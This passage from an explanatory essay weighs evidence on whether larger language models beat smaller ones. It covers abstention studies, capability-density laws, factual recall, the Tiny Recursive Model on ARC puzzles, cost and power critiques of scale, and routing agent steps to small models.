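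Studies that look at size more directly disagree with each other. *AbstentionBench* (2025) finds that the ability to decline unanswerable questions does not improve with scale, and that training models to reason makes it worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that larger reasoning models tend to abstain better. The type of question may explain part of the difference. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that nobody could fulfil. When a request was impossible in theory, models with up to 7 billion parameters made something up 84 percent of the time, while those with 80 billion or more did so 32 percent of the time. When a request involved a plausible-sounding but nonexistent software package from one of two common package collections, even the largest models went along with it 85 percent of the time. Larger models are better at recognizing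 that a request makes no sense, but they can't work out by reasoning alone whether a package exists.

### How quickly small models catch up

The case that a small model can do as well as a large one rests mostly on comparisons over time. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

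According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months. With T for the doubling time, the number of parameters needed for a given score after t months would be:

N(t) = N(0) · 2^(−t/T)

Under one proposed law, the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 12 in a year, so a score that once took 70 billion parameters would take 5.6 billion a year later. The paper that proposed the law concedes that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately. It relies on widely used benchmarks, and developers can tune small models to do well on those.

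The law also fails for knowledge, although small models have become much better at reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 points. If density for factual recall had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. The measured rise was 1.6 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits per parameter.

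Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks.

The best models, however, have improved in the meantime. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of 6 to 12 months amounts to 7 to 14 points. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and the company's o3 scored 147 seven months later. People could soon run a model with o1-mini's abilities at home, but those who needed the best available model were still behind. That gap doesn't matter for a fixed job, such as sorting customer messages.

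Comparisons between models from different years also mix up the effects of size and training. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives Aya 23, whose 8-billion-parameter version beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, as an example of small models overtaking large ones. But BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens, or about two per parameter, when roughly 20 per parameter would have been the best use of its computation. The result shows that a small, well-trained model can beat a large one trained on too little data for its size, much as Chinchilla beat Gopher.

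### Seven million parameters on ARC puzzles

The most extreme example is the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model scored higher than DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from early 2025, with less than 0.01 percent of their parameters.

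The model is another kind of looped transformer. As *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes it, the model keeps two sets of vectors, z_L and z_H, and uses the same small network f to update both:

z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle converted to vectors. The model makes the first update several times, so that z_L incorporates the puzzle and the current z_H, and then makes the second update once. It repeats this cycle several times. As in other looped models, it therefore does more computation than its parameter count suggests.

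The comparison with R1 and the other language models is weak evidence about the effect of size. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the tiny network on puzzles, and it can't hold a conversation or write a program. The language models are general systems that were given the puzzles in a prompt. Small encoders beat much larger prompted models at text classification for the same reason.

Comparing the tiny model with its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, is more informative because both were trained for puzzles. The predecessor has 27 million parameters and uses separate networks for the two updates. It scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, against 44.6 percent for the tiny model, whose better design made up for having about a quarter of the parameters. This is evidence for small networks only on problems that need many steps of reasoning and almost no facts.

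### Is the gain worth the cost?

Even critics of large models usually accept that size helps. *Green AI* (2019) said that spending more on models still improved results, "albeit at an increasingly lower rate". These critics object to the cost, and to how the pursuit of size affects research.

According to the summary in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2025 that scale does not fully explain why models have improved, and that many valuable applications don't need it. They also argued that the economic costs and environmental harm of scale grow out of proportion to its benefits, and that it can distort research priorities and concentrate decisions in a few hands. Drawing on their work, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* recommends that researchers compare every large model with simpler baselines and report the computation,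 energy and memory it takes. It also recommends that reviewers not demand experiments more expensive than those already in a paper.

Supporters of scale can answer the point about cost by saying that prices fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Open models also let people without large budgets use good systems. This is a weaker answer to the point about power, because running an open model is much cheaper than deciding what goes into it, and many of the best small models learned from large ones that only a rich company could train.

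The advice to reviewers has a drawback, because a reviewer who asks for a bigger experiment may have a good reason. Tay and colleagues found designs that beat the ordinary transformer at one size but lost to it at a larger one. A fair compromise would be to accept small experiments for claims about small models and to ask for experiments at several model sizes when a paper claims more.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the gains from scaling are running out. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asks whether bigger is always better because some governments use training computation to decide which models need oversight. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker calls the relationship between training computation and performance highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only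 pretraining loss, not how well a model will do a job. The evidence on the shape of transformers supports the claim about scaling laws, since models with nearly the same loss scored quite differently after fine-tuning.

The best counterargument is that more computation still improves models, even if developers now use it differently. Epoch AI estimates that the top score of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Reasoning uses much more computation for each answer but needs no extra parameters. This counts against the prediction that scaling would stop, but also against equating quality with size. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the researcher Samuel Albanie, who watched sceptical colleagues begin using these systems in 2025 and takes this as support for a "Compute Theory of Everything". Their change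 of mind shows that the models had become useful, but not what made them useful. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post by a researcher who trains models, takes the middle position that bigger models trained with more computation obviously get better "at some level", but that getting this improvement is harder than people assume.

#### Small models for agents

Belcak and colleagues make a narrower proposal in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), which concerns agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by calling other software. Most agents send every step to one large general model, although many of the steps are fairly simple. The paper proposes moving the simple steps to small models and outlines a procedure for converting existing agents. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) supports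 this approach and adds that coordination between programs, not the model, is often the slowest part of such a system. It recommends keeping large models for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning or decisions that affect safety.

If a small model costs 1 unit per step and a large one costs 20, trying the small model first and passing a tenth of the steps on to the large one reduces the average cost from 20 units per step to 3. Walmart's survey classifier worked much like this, and it was cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone.

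But errors compound over a long task. If an agent has to get 100 steps right and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, it finishes 37 percent of its tasks. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent. A difference that hardly shows on a benchmark of single questions can therefore justify a much more expensive model, unless the agent can check its work and recover from mistakes.

Passing hard steps to a larger model also works only if something identifies them as hard. Walmart's system could use its classifier's confidence, but an agent writing code may have no such signal. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the smallest models were the most likely to invent a solution to a problem that has none. A small model that does this will return an answer that looks finished, so the request never reaches the large model. Tests that run the code can catch some of these failures, so the proposal is strongest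 for steps whose results a program can check.
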